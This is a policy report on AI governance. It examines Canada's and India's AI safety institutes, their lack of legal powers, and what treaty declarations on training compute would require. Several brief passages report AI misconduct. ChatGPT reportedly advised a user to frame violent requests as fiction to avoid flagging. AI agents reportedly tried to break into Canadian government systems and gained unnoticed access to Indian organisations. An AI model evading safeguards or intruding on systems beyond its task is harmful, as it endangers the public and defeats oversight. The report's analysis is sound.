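François-Philippe Champagne, then innovation minister, launched CAISI in Montréal on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million (roughly US$36 million) over five years. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes an office in ISED that oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners, while two other organisations handle the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that also runs much of the national AI research programme, funds academics to study questions they choose. The National Research Council (NRC), the largest federal research body, carries out projects for the government.

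Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* that CIFAR receives C$27 million of the total. That leaves C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year, for the office and the NRC's projects. If that yearly amount all went on staff at C$150,000 each, it would pay for about 30 people. The actual number of staff is not public, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute's website does not list a head.

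By late 2025 CIFAR had funded ten short projects and two longer ones, on fabricated evidence in the courts and on AI models' bias against dialects. The NRC had begun 13 more projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots and autonomous AI agents, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. Working with foreign institutes, CAISI published test results and an inventory of risk assessment tools in February 2025, then a research agenda on AI-generated content in July. It also contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to the network's joint tests. Its first blog post, on what evaluators should disclose about their tests, appeared in July 2026. CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of a leading model under its own name.

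The national AI strategy of June 2026 commits C$50 million to expanding CAISI, and in December the government added C$2 million for research on cyber defence. Canada and Britain announced a renewed partnership on 13 October. CAISI and the British institute will share information on the most capable models and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Exchanges would be a cheap way for CAISI to learn from a much larger institute. But as in Japan and Korea, none of the announced work concerns checking declared training runs.

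### What a minister can change alone

CAISI has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, sue or make a binding contract in its own name. Its cooperation agreement with Australia, for example, is between the two countries' industry departments. The Canadian department's legal basis is the Department of Industry Act, which gives powers and duties to the minister. The minister could rename CAISI, merge it with another office, change its research priorities or cut its staff without asking Parliament. Parliament votes the department's budget each year, but CAISI receives only about C$10 million of roughly C$8 billion. In 2025 CAISI passed from the innovation minister to Evan Solomon, the new minister for AI, which required no act of Parliament. CIFAR's share is somewhat safer because it is based on a signed agreement.

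The ministry is much more durable than the institute. It also has experience of inspection, since it administers the Weights and Measures Act and the Electricity and Gas Inspection Act, both listed in ISED's *Ministerial transition book* (2025). Its inspectors can enter business premises to check scales and meters. These laws would not let them count processors, but their skills would be useful to a treaty authority, because electricity meter readings are one of the few records of a training run that the developer does not produce.

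CAISI has no legal power to require a company to hand over training logs, show it an unreleased model or disclose how many chips it has. When CAISI opened, officials had not decided whether it would ask to test models before release. CAISI has since signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Toronto company and Canada's best-known developer of language models. Cohere's head of government affairs told Hemmadi that start-ups would be more likely to take part if the tests covered what their customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias. That is reasonable for a voluntary programme, but a treaty authority would ask about the size of training runs, which few customers care about.

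### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about violence but had not told the police, and the shooter had opened a second account. Solomon called in the company's executives and then held a video call with its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 4 March.

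Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) reported that Altman agreed to report on the new systems OpenAI was developing to identify dangerous users, set up a direct contact with the federal police, and refer users in distress to local services. Solomon said he would ask CAISI to examine the company's model and advise his office. He also said Altman had agreed to review older cases under the new standards, but OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this when a reporter for BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* asked about it. Many of the promises repeated those in a letter OpenAI had sent a week earlier.

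On 10 April Solomon announced that CAISI had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Twenty days later he told reporters that CAISI was still working out "exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. He said the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms, and that the government had to see the information before it could regulate. CAISI's report does not appear to have become public by December.

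The table compares what OpenAI provided with the legal means of obtaining it.

| Information | What OpenAI did | Legal means of compelling it |
|---|---|---|
| The shooter's conversations | had not shared them with the government in March | a court order obtained by the police; disclosure in a lawsuit |
| Safety protocols | was still negotiating access on 30 April | none for CAISI; the Privacy Commissioner could demand those relevant to an investigation into personal data |
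| Report on new detection systems | promised it in March | none for CAISI |
| Review of older cases | agreed, according to Solomon | none for CAISI |

The Privacy Commissioner, who reports to Parliament, can compel evidence and enter a company's offices, but only to investigate how it handles personal information. A training run that exceeded a treaty limit would usually not raise a privacy issue. The police can investigate only if they suspect a crime, and even with a court order, they may need American help to obtain records that a company keeps in the United States.

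The public learned what was in the accounts from *Mother Jones*, where Mark Follman reported in September that he had reviewed large parts of the shooter's history. ChatGPT had explained why the first account was flagged and advised presenting violent requests as fiction. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the company declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California for negligence. The province claims that the company has not engaged meaningfully with either government on safety since the attack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. This is one side's allegation, but it contrasts with the minister's account that engagement was "well underway".

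OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Eight people were dead, the minister was threatening regulation, and the company had apologised. Yet 57 days after the call with Altman, the two sides were still settling what CAISI would see. Companies would feel much less pressure to send figures to a treaty authority about training runs that had hurt nobody.

In a second case, AI agents tried to get into the systems of Library and Archives Canada in May and June 2026. The research company Transluce discovered the attempts, which were simple and failed, and told the government. Transluce did not have enough evidence to attribute them to OpenAI's agents, though the methods resembled earlier activity it had linked to those agents. OpenAI said it was checking the findings and had given Canadian authorities initial information, according to *AI agenti pokušali pristupiti sistemima kanadske vlade*,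 the Bosnian broadcaster RTV Slon's version of a Reuters report. The government depended on an outside company to notice the attempts and on a developer to decide what to disclose about them.

### The commissioner who never took office

The government would have had more powers under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which it introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The act would have applied to businesses that designed, developed, supplied or operated AI systems in international or interprovincial trade. Its main duties concerned "high-impact" systems, which the government would have defined later by regulation. A company responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce the system's risks, monitor whether its measures worked, keep records, and notify the minister if the system caused or was likely to cause material harm.

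If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a developer had skipped its risk assessment, he could have demanded the records and ordered the company to carry out an audit or hire an independent auditor at its own expense. He could then have ordered it to fix what the audit found. If a high-impact system created a serious risk of imminent harm, he could have ordered the company to stop using it or making it available. The Federal Court could have enforced these orders as its own. A company that broke the main duties or gave the minister false information would have faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

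The bill gave these powers to the minister. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, a senior official in the minister's department, would have helped the minister and held only the powers that the minister chose to delegate. Critics objected that the department promoting AI would also be policing it. In late 2023 Champagne proposed amendments to clarify the commissioner's role and add duties for general-purpose AI systems. A parliamentary committee was still studying the bill on 6 January 2025, when the Governor General ended the session of Parliament on Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's advice. The bill lapsed, as unfinished government bills do at the end of a session.

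The act would have suited a treaty better than the present Japanese outline in one respect, because it covered companies that develop AI as well as those that offer it to the public. It would also have let the minister appoint outside analysts and share companies' confidential information with them, which a ministry would need if CAISI did its technical work. But the bill as introduced required no regular declarations and contained no power of entry. It addressed harm from high-impact systems, so the minister could not have ordered an audit just because a developer had used too much computation. It also exempted federal government institutions, which a treaty would have to cover now that the government plans a public AI supercomputer.

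### What the government has done instead

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. It promises stronger privacy protection, online safety rules and better transparency about AI. It relies on cooperation for the most capable models. Bennett Jones' *Canada's AI for All Strategy* lists commitments to work "with frontier AI companies" on safety and to create a Canadian certification programme for trusted AI, but it lists no duty for developers to report to the state.

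Six days later Marc Miller, the culture minister, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It is best known for a temporary ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but it also covers chatbots. Their operators would have to intervene when a user is in crisis and could not let a chatbot pose as a human, according to DLA Piper (2026). A new Digital Safety Commission, independent of the ministries, would investigate companies and enforce the rules. It could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, and offences could cost up to C$20 million or 5 per cent, whichever is higher in each case, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*. For a company with revenue of C$10 billion, the maximum for an ordinary penalty would be C$300 million.

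The Government of Canada's page *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* accepts that voluntary action has not kept pace with online harm. The same argument applies to declarations of training runs, which the bill would not require. Like the Japanese outline, the bill deals with services and their users, so it would not cover unreleased models or rented chips. The commission might have been able to demand OpenAI's protocols for handling violent users, but it would have had little reason to ask how many chips the company had used.

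The bill may not pass. It is the government's third attempt to regulate online platforms, and earlier bills stalled over fears that a powerful regulator could limit free speech, according to The Logic's *Online harms regulator to police AI, social media platforms*. The chatbot rules were still proposals in late September, when Solomon cited them as evidence of Canada's leadership on AI safety. A treaty authority that depended on this commission would be drawn into a dispute about speech that is unrelated to data centres.

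Canada has been more ambitious abroad. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability board". According to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026), Solomon told reporters on 3 December that the board had become urgent, but did not say whether other governments had agreed to create one. The model is the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations, but has no treaty behind it and cannot send inspectors into a bank. Canada could join a board like that without giving anyone at home new powers. In November the government also signed a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris with other states and with developers including Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*), but signing it did not make any of these developers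 answerable to a Canadian inspector.

### A ministry with companies to promote

CAISI is not independent of the minister, who asked it to examine OpenAI, described its progress to the press and would receive its advice. The Canadian public therefore heard about the examination only from him, and he had to correct his first account within three weeks. A minister would find it harder to overrule an institute or misreport its findings if it had to publish them or send them directly to a treaty organisation.

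ISED's mandate to foster a growing and competitive economy is a bigger obstacle. Its plan for 2025–26 listed AI infrastructure and AI safety as a single priority, and one of the six pillars of its *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) is "Scaling Canadian AI Champions". The government wants to help these companies obtain computing power and capital and to be an important early customer for them, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026). Solomon is also responsible for the federal development agency for southern Ontario, where Cohere has its headquarters.

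The government's dealings with Cohere show how these roles conflict. In December 2024 it promised the company up to C$240 million for computing capacity in Canada. As with Korea's support for data centres, officials might have to punish a false declaration about capacity that their government had helped pay for. CAISI's agreement with Cohere adds to the difficulty, because CAISI has no right to the access Cohere gives it.

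CAISI depends less on companies than these facts may suggest, because the state funds it. Conflicts of interest are more likely among academics. The council that guides CIFAR's research programme includes representatives of Canada's three national AI institutes, Mila in Montréal, Vector in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). These institutes train models themselves, so if a treaty covered research computing, many of the Canadians best qualified to check a declaration would have colleagues who had to file one.

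### What there would be to declare

Cohere, Canada's leading developer, would be the obvious first company to file a declaration. Its model Command A, released in 2025, has 111 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. By that rule, a model of this size reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 1.5 trillion tokens, fewer than most developers now use for such a model. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid any new training run like Command A's. Under a treaty that used Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Cohere would have nothing to report unless it trained a model of this size on about 150 trillion tokens, which is probably more than it has ever used.

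This would affect Canadian politics as well as the size of the authority. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, already objects to a few Silicon Valley companies setting the rules and trying "to pull up the ladder behind them" (CityNews, *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world*, 2026). If a limit stopped Cohere from training models its American rivals had already built, he would take it as proof that they were doing this, and he would complain to the ministry that administered the treaty.

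LawZero, the non-profit organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, could be another declarant. Canada and Germany are investing up to C$300 million, half of it Canadian, in its effort to build a new kind of AI that is safe by design. A treaty that counted computation would apply to safety researchers as well as commercial developers. Most start-ups would matter less. By 2024, about 30 Canadian generative AI companies had each raised more than US$1 million in a single deal since 2019, but companies of this size usually rent their processors, so the chip register in the draft by Scher and colleagues would mainly concern data centre owners.

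The number of those sites is likely to grow. The strategy includes a public AI supercomputer and more Canadian-controlled cloud computing, and in 2025 the telecommunications company Bell announced AI data centres in British Columbia planned to total 500 megawatts. One megawatt can run about 800 H100 processors, 50 times the number at which the chip rules of Scher and colleagues begin. University clusters and medium-sized commercial sites would therefore also have to make declarations under those rules, though probably not under Baker and colleagues' far higher threshold.

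A federal authority would need the provinces' help to find the smaller sites. Provincial governments own many of the large electric utilities, including Hydro-Québec and BC Hydro, which know who has asked for several megawatts and where. The authority has no general right to that information, so it would need either a legal power to obtain customer records or agreements with the utilities.

### Reviving the commissioner or passing a narrow law

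Ottawa could bring back the commissioner and add treaty duties to a general AI act. The office would have daily domestic work, so it could keep a permanent staff and learn which companies' accounts to trust. Its audit power would be useful between inspections. The new act would have to fill the gaps in the old one, cover data-centre owners and let officials share reports abroad. It should also make the commissioner an independent officer with their own powers, because inspection would hardly be separate from promotion if the commissioner remained an ISED official.

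Parliament could instead pass a short enabling law that covers only what the treaty requires, much as Canada's chemical weapons statute does for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law could also authorise CAISI's staff to read declarations and join visits. Parliament would not have to decide what counts as a high-impact system or how an AI should treat a job applicant, questions that helped delay the earlier bill for two and a half years.

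A narrow law would probably be safer in court as well. Canada's federal government can sign a treaty on any subject, but that does not let Parliament legislate on provincial matters, which largely include business within a province. The Privy Council, then Canada's highest court, established this in the *Labour Conventions* case of 1937. The Supreme Court has upheld federal control of toxic substances under the criminal law power, which might also support a ban on dangerous training runs, enforced by inspections. A general act covering AI in lending, hiring and housing would be more vulnerable to a challenge.

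Under either law, the government would have to convince companies that it can keep their secrets. In late 2026 an apparent cyberattack affected some 125,000 documents in a federal online system for export controls. Developers would cite this incident when officials asked where their chips were and how they trained their models. The law could make it a crime for officials to disclose this information, but it would also have to fund systems that outsiders cannot easily break into.

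The narrow law is the better route for a treaty, especially if Parliament puts the authority outside ISED and keeps CAISI as its technical arm. The authority might have little to do if the treaty set a high threshold, but it could borrow inspectors from other federal bodies. But Parliament cannot write the law until the treaty's thresholds and inspection rules exist. If the government wanted powers over developers before then, it would have to revive some version of the commissioner.

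## India: a network of research bodies under a government mission

Like Canada, India has no AI act and no statute for its AI safety institute. The IndiaAI Safety Institute is also the least developed of the five, because officials were still discussing how to set it up almost two years after announcing it. But the ministry responsible for the institute also oversees a cybersecurity agency that can demand information from any data centre in the country, and people who refuse can go to prison. The agency may use this power only for cybersecurity, so it could not collect declarations about training runs, but Parliament could copy much of the wording into a law that covered them.

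### An institute still to be constituted

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) announced the institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, its programme of subsidies for computing, data, models and start-ups. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" model in which universities, research institutions and private companies join a central hub and take on projects under the Mission's Safe and Trusted AI programme.

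Official accounts differ on whether the institute exists yet. In February 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India had created a "dedicated mechanism" by launching it (EdexLive, *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment*). A month later the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work. But in October the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, described it as not yet formally constituted (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). On 24 November NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* listed a safety institute among the things the government was considering. These accounts are compatible if India has so far funded research in the institute's name without building an organisation.

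In an October opinion article in Hindustan Times, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, Rudra Chaudhuri writes that MeitY advertised for a director in May 2026. The ministry does not appear to have named anyone since or published a staff number. Researchers at the spokes presumably remain employees of their universities and companies. The hub's staff would probably work for the ministry or the Mission, but MeitY has not made this clear. Chaudhuri wants something stronger than another unit inside a ministry, and compares the task to founding India's Atomic Energy Commission in 1948 and its space agency in 1969.

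The institute's spending is equally hard to establish. The Mission has Rs 10,371.92 crore for five years (a crore is ten million, making this about US$1.1 billion). Safe and Trusted AI accounts for Rs 20.46 crore of that (a little over US$2 million), according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). The newspaper calls these sums expenditure, but they add up to the budget the government approved in March 2024, so they are probably allocations. The Mission's computing programme gets 223 times as much as Safe and Trusted AI. Spread evenly, the safety money comes to about Rs 4 crore a year, which has to cover all the research projects as well as any institute. Canada spends more than 15 times that a year on its institute and the two organisations that work with it.

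Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital rights group Access Now told ThePrint in February 2026 that the government had come to describe the institute as "virtual", and that it was unclear how much the government had spent on it. A general shortage of money is probably not causing the delay. The government allocated Rs 2,000 crore to the whole Mission for the financial year 2025–26 and then cut this to Rs 800 crore, after the Mission had spent only Rs 19.25 crore the year before.

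By October 2026 the Mission had 13 projects under Safe and Trusted AI. The subjects MeitY has described include bias, privacy, explaining a model's decisions and machine unlearning (making a model forget some of its training data). The institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of any model. Ayush reported a complaint by Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. Chaudhuri writes that work on Indian benchmarks has begun, but that no Indian body is dedicated to testing the models released to Indian users. The projects would give a treaty authority some useful contacts among researchers, but nobody whose job is to check declarations.

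### What the Guidelines set up

On 5 November 2025 MeitY released the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, drafted by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras. The committee proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate the ministries and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it. The institute would do research, test AI systems, draft standards and represent India among foreign institutes. Existing regulators would continue to handle enforcement in their own fields, so the Reserve Bank of India would still supervise banks' use of AI.

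MeitY set up the first two bodies in April 2026, with some changes. The table compares the proposal with Nadkarni's description in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for a privacy professionals' association.

| | Proposed in November 2025 | Set up in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating body | AI Governance Group | AI Governance and Economic Group |
| Its chair | the government's principal scientific adviser | Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT |
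| Sector regulators | members | left out |
| Expert committee | experts in technology, law, administration and security | chaired by MeitY's top civil servant, with academics and industry associations |

A minister now chairs the group, although the committee wanted a scientist, and the group has a broader economic brief. It will study AI's effect on jobs, sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", and plan the next decade of deployment. Critics noticed that it leaves out the regulators, which are supposed to enforce the law. The committee had also proposed a seat for the foreign ministry, but the ministry is not among the members Nadkarni names, which would be a further difficulty for a treaty. The group could still decide which ministry should lead on a treaty, but it could not collect declarations itself.

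The Guidelines create no duties for firms. The committee asked companies to obey existing laws, adopt voluntary safeguards, publish transparency reports and handle complaints. It said the voluntary measures carry no penalties, and the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary, acknowledges that they are not legally enforceable. The committee also wanted a national database where organisations could report AI incidents without fear of penalties. It advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary. These are defensible ways to encourage a young industry to be candid, but they would not produce treaty declarations.

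The institute gets no powers either. The committee listed it among the advisory bodies. Testing AI systems is one of its tasks, but a company could refuse to hand over a model. One recommendation comes close to what a treaty would need, which is that regulators should understand who builds AI systems and how data and computing power pass between them. A chip register would provide some of that information, but the committee only suggested exploring ways to increase transparency.

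### What the emergency response team can demand

Within MeitY, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency for cyber incidents, has the closest thing to a treaty power. Section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000 allows it to demand information from service providers, data centres, companies and any other person, and to give them directions. Anyone who fails to comply faces up to a year in prison, a fine, or both. In 2023 Parliament raised the maximum fine from 100,000 rupees to 10 million rupees (roughly US$100,000).

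In some respects this power is stronger than those of the other four countries. Unlike the Korean ministry, CERT-In does not need to suspect a violation, and it can question people who hold no licence, which Singapore's IMDA generally cannot do. But it may use section 70B only for its own functions, which include collecting information on cyber incidents, forecasting them, coordinating the response and issuing security guidelines.

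CERT-In has interpreted those functions broadly. Its 2022 directions under section 70B require organisations to report many kinds of incident within six hours, and require data centres and cloud providers to keep customer records for five years, including the dates of hire and the stated purpose. In June 2026 it issued guidelines for companies that supply software, hardware or cloud services to India, wherever they are based. These suppliers are to report serious weaknesses in their products immediately, and CERT-In itself may enforce this, according to Mondaq's *CERT-In's New AI-Vulnerability Guidelines*.

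In November CERT-In added guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems. Companies are to keep training data, model settings and later changes traceable so that others can verify them, according to The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents*. Such records would be valuable to a treaty inspector. However, CERT-In did not say which legal provision the guidelines rest on, when they take effect or what happens to companies that ignore them, as Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) pointed out. The six-hour deadline for reporting incidents is backed by the 2022 directions, but the legal force of the other guidelines is uncertain.

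Suppose a foreign developer rents 2,000 processors in Mumbai for four months and trains a model above a treaty's limit. If hackers broke into the data centre, CERT-In could ask who the customer was and probably see the contract. Without an incident, it would have no good reason to ask how much computation the customer had used. The ministry already counts AI agents that exceed their tasks as cyber incidents, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), so CERT-In could ask much more if the finished model later broke into an Indian company's network, though the training run would be long over by then.

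The government could not use section 70B to require treaty declarations, except perhaps those that concerned a cyber incident. A government lawyer could argue for a wider reading, because the most capable models can find and exploit software flaws, and knowing who is training them might help CERT-In forecast attacks. That argument might justify an occasional question to a developer whose model was known to be good at hacking, but it is a weak basis for quarterly declarations from every owner of 16 processors, most of whom pose no such threat. Courts also tend to read a provision narrowly when people can go to prison under it.

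The section also does not give CERT-In a power of entry. Even within cybersecurity, the agency has to know whom to ask. On 15 October 2026 it disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had gained access to Indian organisations' systems without any of those organisations noticing. The Indian Express reported that CERT-In knew this because the developers had found the intrusions in their own reviews and reported them voluntarily.

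### The argument for existing law

The Guidelines reflect the government's view, held until October 2026, that India did not need a separate AI law. The committee reasoned that laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime already covered many of the risks, provided regulators enforced them promptly. Parliament could fill particular gaps by amendment. Voluntary measures would meanwhile provide evidence about which rules should become binding, without burdening the industry early on.

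NDTV's *India Needs Sector-Specific AI Rules, Not Omnibus Law* also argues that an AI system's risks depend on its use, so a mistake in a radiology report calls for different rules from a mistake in an advertisement. It warns that laws written for one technology may not last. Regulators have started to take this sector-specific approach. According to Mint's *AI governance* (2026), by late 2026 the Reserve Bank had published draft guidelines on model risk and the telecommunications regulator had proposed incident reporting for its own industry.

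Critics reply that this leaves gaps, especially over autonomous AI agents and who is responsible for them. N. S. Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that India's caution had consistently led to delay. She accepted the rules for intermediaries (online platforms and similar services) as a stopgap, but wanted specific criminal provisions to deter misuse and a law that applied to anyone who used AI.

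A treaty on training runs would strengthen the critics' case. A bank's lending model falls under the banking regulator, but a company that trains a general-purpose model and keeps it in its own data centre has no sector regulator and may not have harmed anybody. The committee said that India's approach was to govern applications of AI and not the underlying technology, which the proposed treaties would limit. The government could be right about domestic harms and still need a new law for a treaty.

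Vaishnaw changed the government's position on 23 October. He said that the risks had crossed a threshold and called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*. He wanted the rules to be globally aligned and cited the principles countries had agreed for nuclear power. He also said there must be some way of stopping AI systems that get out of control, but not who would stop them. These remarks suggest he might be open to a treaty, though he also said that the government's bias had always been towards innovation.

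Officials have since discussed separate rules for the most powerful models. NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law* reports that they may consider vetting such models before release and defining them partly by training compute. A compute threshold would give an Indian regulator its first clear reason to ask about the size of a training run. Vetting before release would be less useful because it would have much the same gaps as the Japanese bill.

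The timetable for legislation is uncertain. On 16 November, NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported, citing unnamed sources, that a draft law was in its final stages. It said MeitY might publish a consultation paper in December, take comments for 60 days and consider introducing a bill in the Budget Session, which usually begins around the end of January. Eight days later, officials told NDTV that the paper was still being vetted internally and that drafting would begin only after ministries and the public had commented. They again mentioned using existing laws where possible. Even on the faster timetable, a consultation that opened in mid-December would run until mid-February, so expecting a bill in that session seems optimistic.

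### Declarations in a hub-and-spoke network

A network of universities would suit part of a treaty's technical work. Indian universities already employ many of the engineers who could check a declaration, and a small hub could borrow the ones each case required. India's size also makes a network useful, because an engineer at a university in Chennai could reach a local data centre faster than an official from Delhi.

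The OPCW's designated laboratories show that scattered experts can serve an inspection system, but the laboratories have a narrow job, and others decide what a result means for the state concerned. India's arrangement is looser, with the spokes taking up research projects. If the spokes were to check declarations, the hub would have to give them common methods and make the final judgement itself.

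Suppose a spoke concludes from a company's electricity records that the company declared only half of its computing, while engineers at the hub find the records consistent. Foreign inspectors on site expect India's representative to review their findings within 24 hours. Somebody has to choose between the two readings, sign for India and answer for the decision. The Guidelines do not give anyone that responsibility, and the institute's director, once appointed, would have no authority over a professor employed by a university.

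Confidential data would also be at risk. In one of the incidents reported in 2026, an AI agent used information supplied by an American company to get into the systems of an Indian contractor that had once worked for the company. A declaration passed from the hub to several spokes would be similarly exposed, because a thief would need to break into only one of them, and a university laboratory or a start-up is unlikely to be as well protected as a ministry. The hub could reduce the risk by keeping declarations on its own machines and having experts read them there, though this would make the network less convenient.

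Some spokes would also have to file declarations themselves, since IndiaAI invited private companies to join and many universities own or rent processors. The hub could bar a spoke from cases involving itself, its funders or its competitors, but this would not remove the Mission's own conflict of interest. By June 2026 the Mission's subsidised computing scheme included more than 45,000 processors, provided by fifteen companies, an average of about 3,000 each. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, almost all of these companies would presumably have to register their chips. As with Korea's subsidised data centres, part of the register would be easy to compile, but the Mission would be checking companies that it pays.

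The Mission's models would raise the same problem. In November 2026 MeitY presented EKA-1, which the Bengaluru company Socket AI had developed under the Mission's foundation-model programme. Financial Express reported that it has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. The training run comes to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb applied to Cohere's model, assuming that EKA-1 uses all its parameters for every token. That is slightly above the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An institute inside the Mission would have to report a similar project by its own parent as a violation.

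This calculation also undercuts the ministry's argument in September that India had no reason to pause because it was "not at the frontier end" of AI, as Business Standard reported. That is true of the most capable models, and under a threshold like Korea's 10^26 FLOP, India might have few training runs to declare. But under a strict treaty, India would have to stop work that it regards as modest and useful.

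### What an enabling law would have to create

India would have an easier constitutional path than Canada. Article 253 of its constitution lets Parliament make any law needed to carry out a treaty, even on subjects that otherwise belong to the states. India already has a separate statute for its chemical weapons authority, so a short law confined to the treaty's duties would have a precedent.

The law would first have to require declarations from anyone who owns or operates enough processors, or who carries out a large enough training run. India has no statutory definition of AI, and agreeing on one for a general AI law could take years. A treaty law could avoid much of that argument by defining processors and amounts of computation instead. To compel the declarations, the drafters could copy section 70B's list of people who must answer, which already names data centres, and change the purpose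 from cybersecurity to the treaty. They would also need to make false declarations an offence and raise the fine far above one crore rupees, which would buy only three or four H100 processors at the price Scher and colleagues assume.

India would need new powers to enter premises and to stop training runs. The power of entry would need the same scope as in Korea, covering routine visits and entry by foreign inspectors. Vaishnaw's remark about stopping AI systems suggests some sympathy for stopping illegal runs, but he was talking about systems that were out of control, and an illegal run may be working exactly as its developer intended.

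Parliament would then have to name the national authority. CERT-In is a candidate because it has experience demanding information, and its 24-hour incident desk would help India acknowledge notices within the required hour. But it learned of the 2026 intrusions only because developers came forward, and they might be slower to do so if the same agency could punish them over their training runs. A new office in MeitY, separate from the Mission and with the same safeguards as the office suggested for Korea, would better protect CERT-In's relationship with developers. It could still receive notices through CERT-In's desk.

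The institute needs its own legal status to be the technical arm. The law could give it a director, permanent staff and the right to sign contracts with the spokes. The law would also have to let the authority share declarations with named experts, bind those experts to secrecy wherever they work, and set security standards for any place that holds the data. Companies would also want to know what the public could obtain under India's Right to Information Act. The act protects trade secrets, but officials can release them if they find a larger public interest. The government exempted CERT-In from most of the act in 2023, and Parliament would have to decide whether treaty declarations deserved similar protection.

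## How the same five countries built their chemical weapons authorities

India's chemical weapons statute could serve as a model for a treaty law on AI, and the other four countries have similar statutes. All five signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. Each eventually gave a public body the power to make companies file declarations and to bring foreign inspectors into their plants, which no AI institute in these countries can do. Japan and, it seems, Korea had these powers in force when the Convention took effect in April 1997, but India's authority did not get them until 2005.

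### Laws that came early and laws that came late

The table counts an authority as working from the day its main powers over industry took effect, even if an office with that name opened earlier. The years run from signature.

| | Ratification | Law passed | Powers in force | Years to law | Years to working authority | Authority today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | September 1995 | April 1995 | April 1997 | 2.2 | 4.3 | economy ministry |
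| Korea | April 1997 | 1996 | probably April 1997 | 3 to 4 | about 4.3 | industry ministry |
| Singapore | May 1997 | April 2000 | June 2000 | 7.3 | 7.4 | Singapore Customs |
| Canada | September 1995 | July 1995 | January 2001 | 2.5 | 8.0 | foreign ministry |
| India | September 1996 | 2000 | July 2005 | 7 to 8 | 12.5 | Cabinet Secretariat |

Japan's *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* was the earliest of the five laws. The government promulgated it on 5 April 1995, sixteen days after the sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Officials had probably begun drafting it well before the attack, since few governments could write 48 articles on chemical licensing in two weeks. But the attack must have helped it pass the Diet, and may explain why the bans and licensing rules took effect that May, two years before the Convention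 did. Most of the articles on declarations by ordinary chemical firms, and all those on foreign inspectors, did not take effect until the Convention did, on 29 April 1997.

Korea, like Japan, passed its law before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its industry ministry runs the system, so in both countries the authority belongs to a ministry that also promotes the industry it checks.

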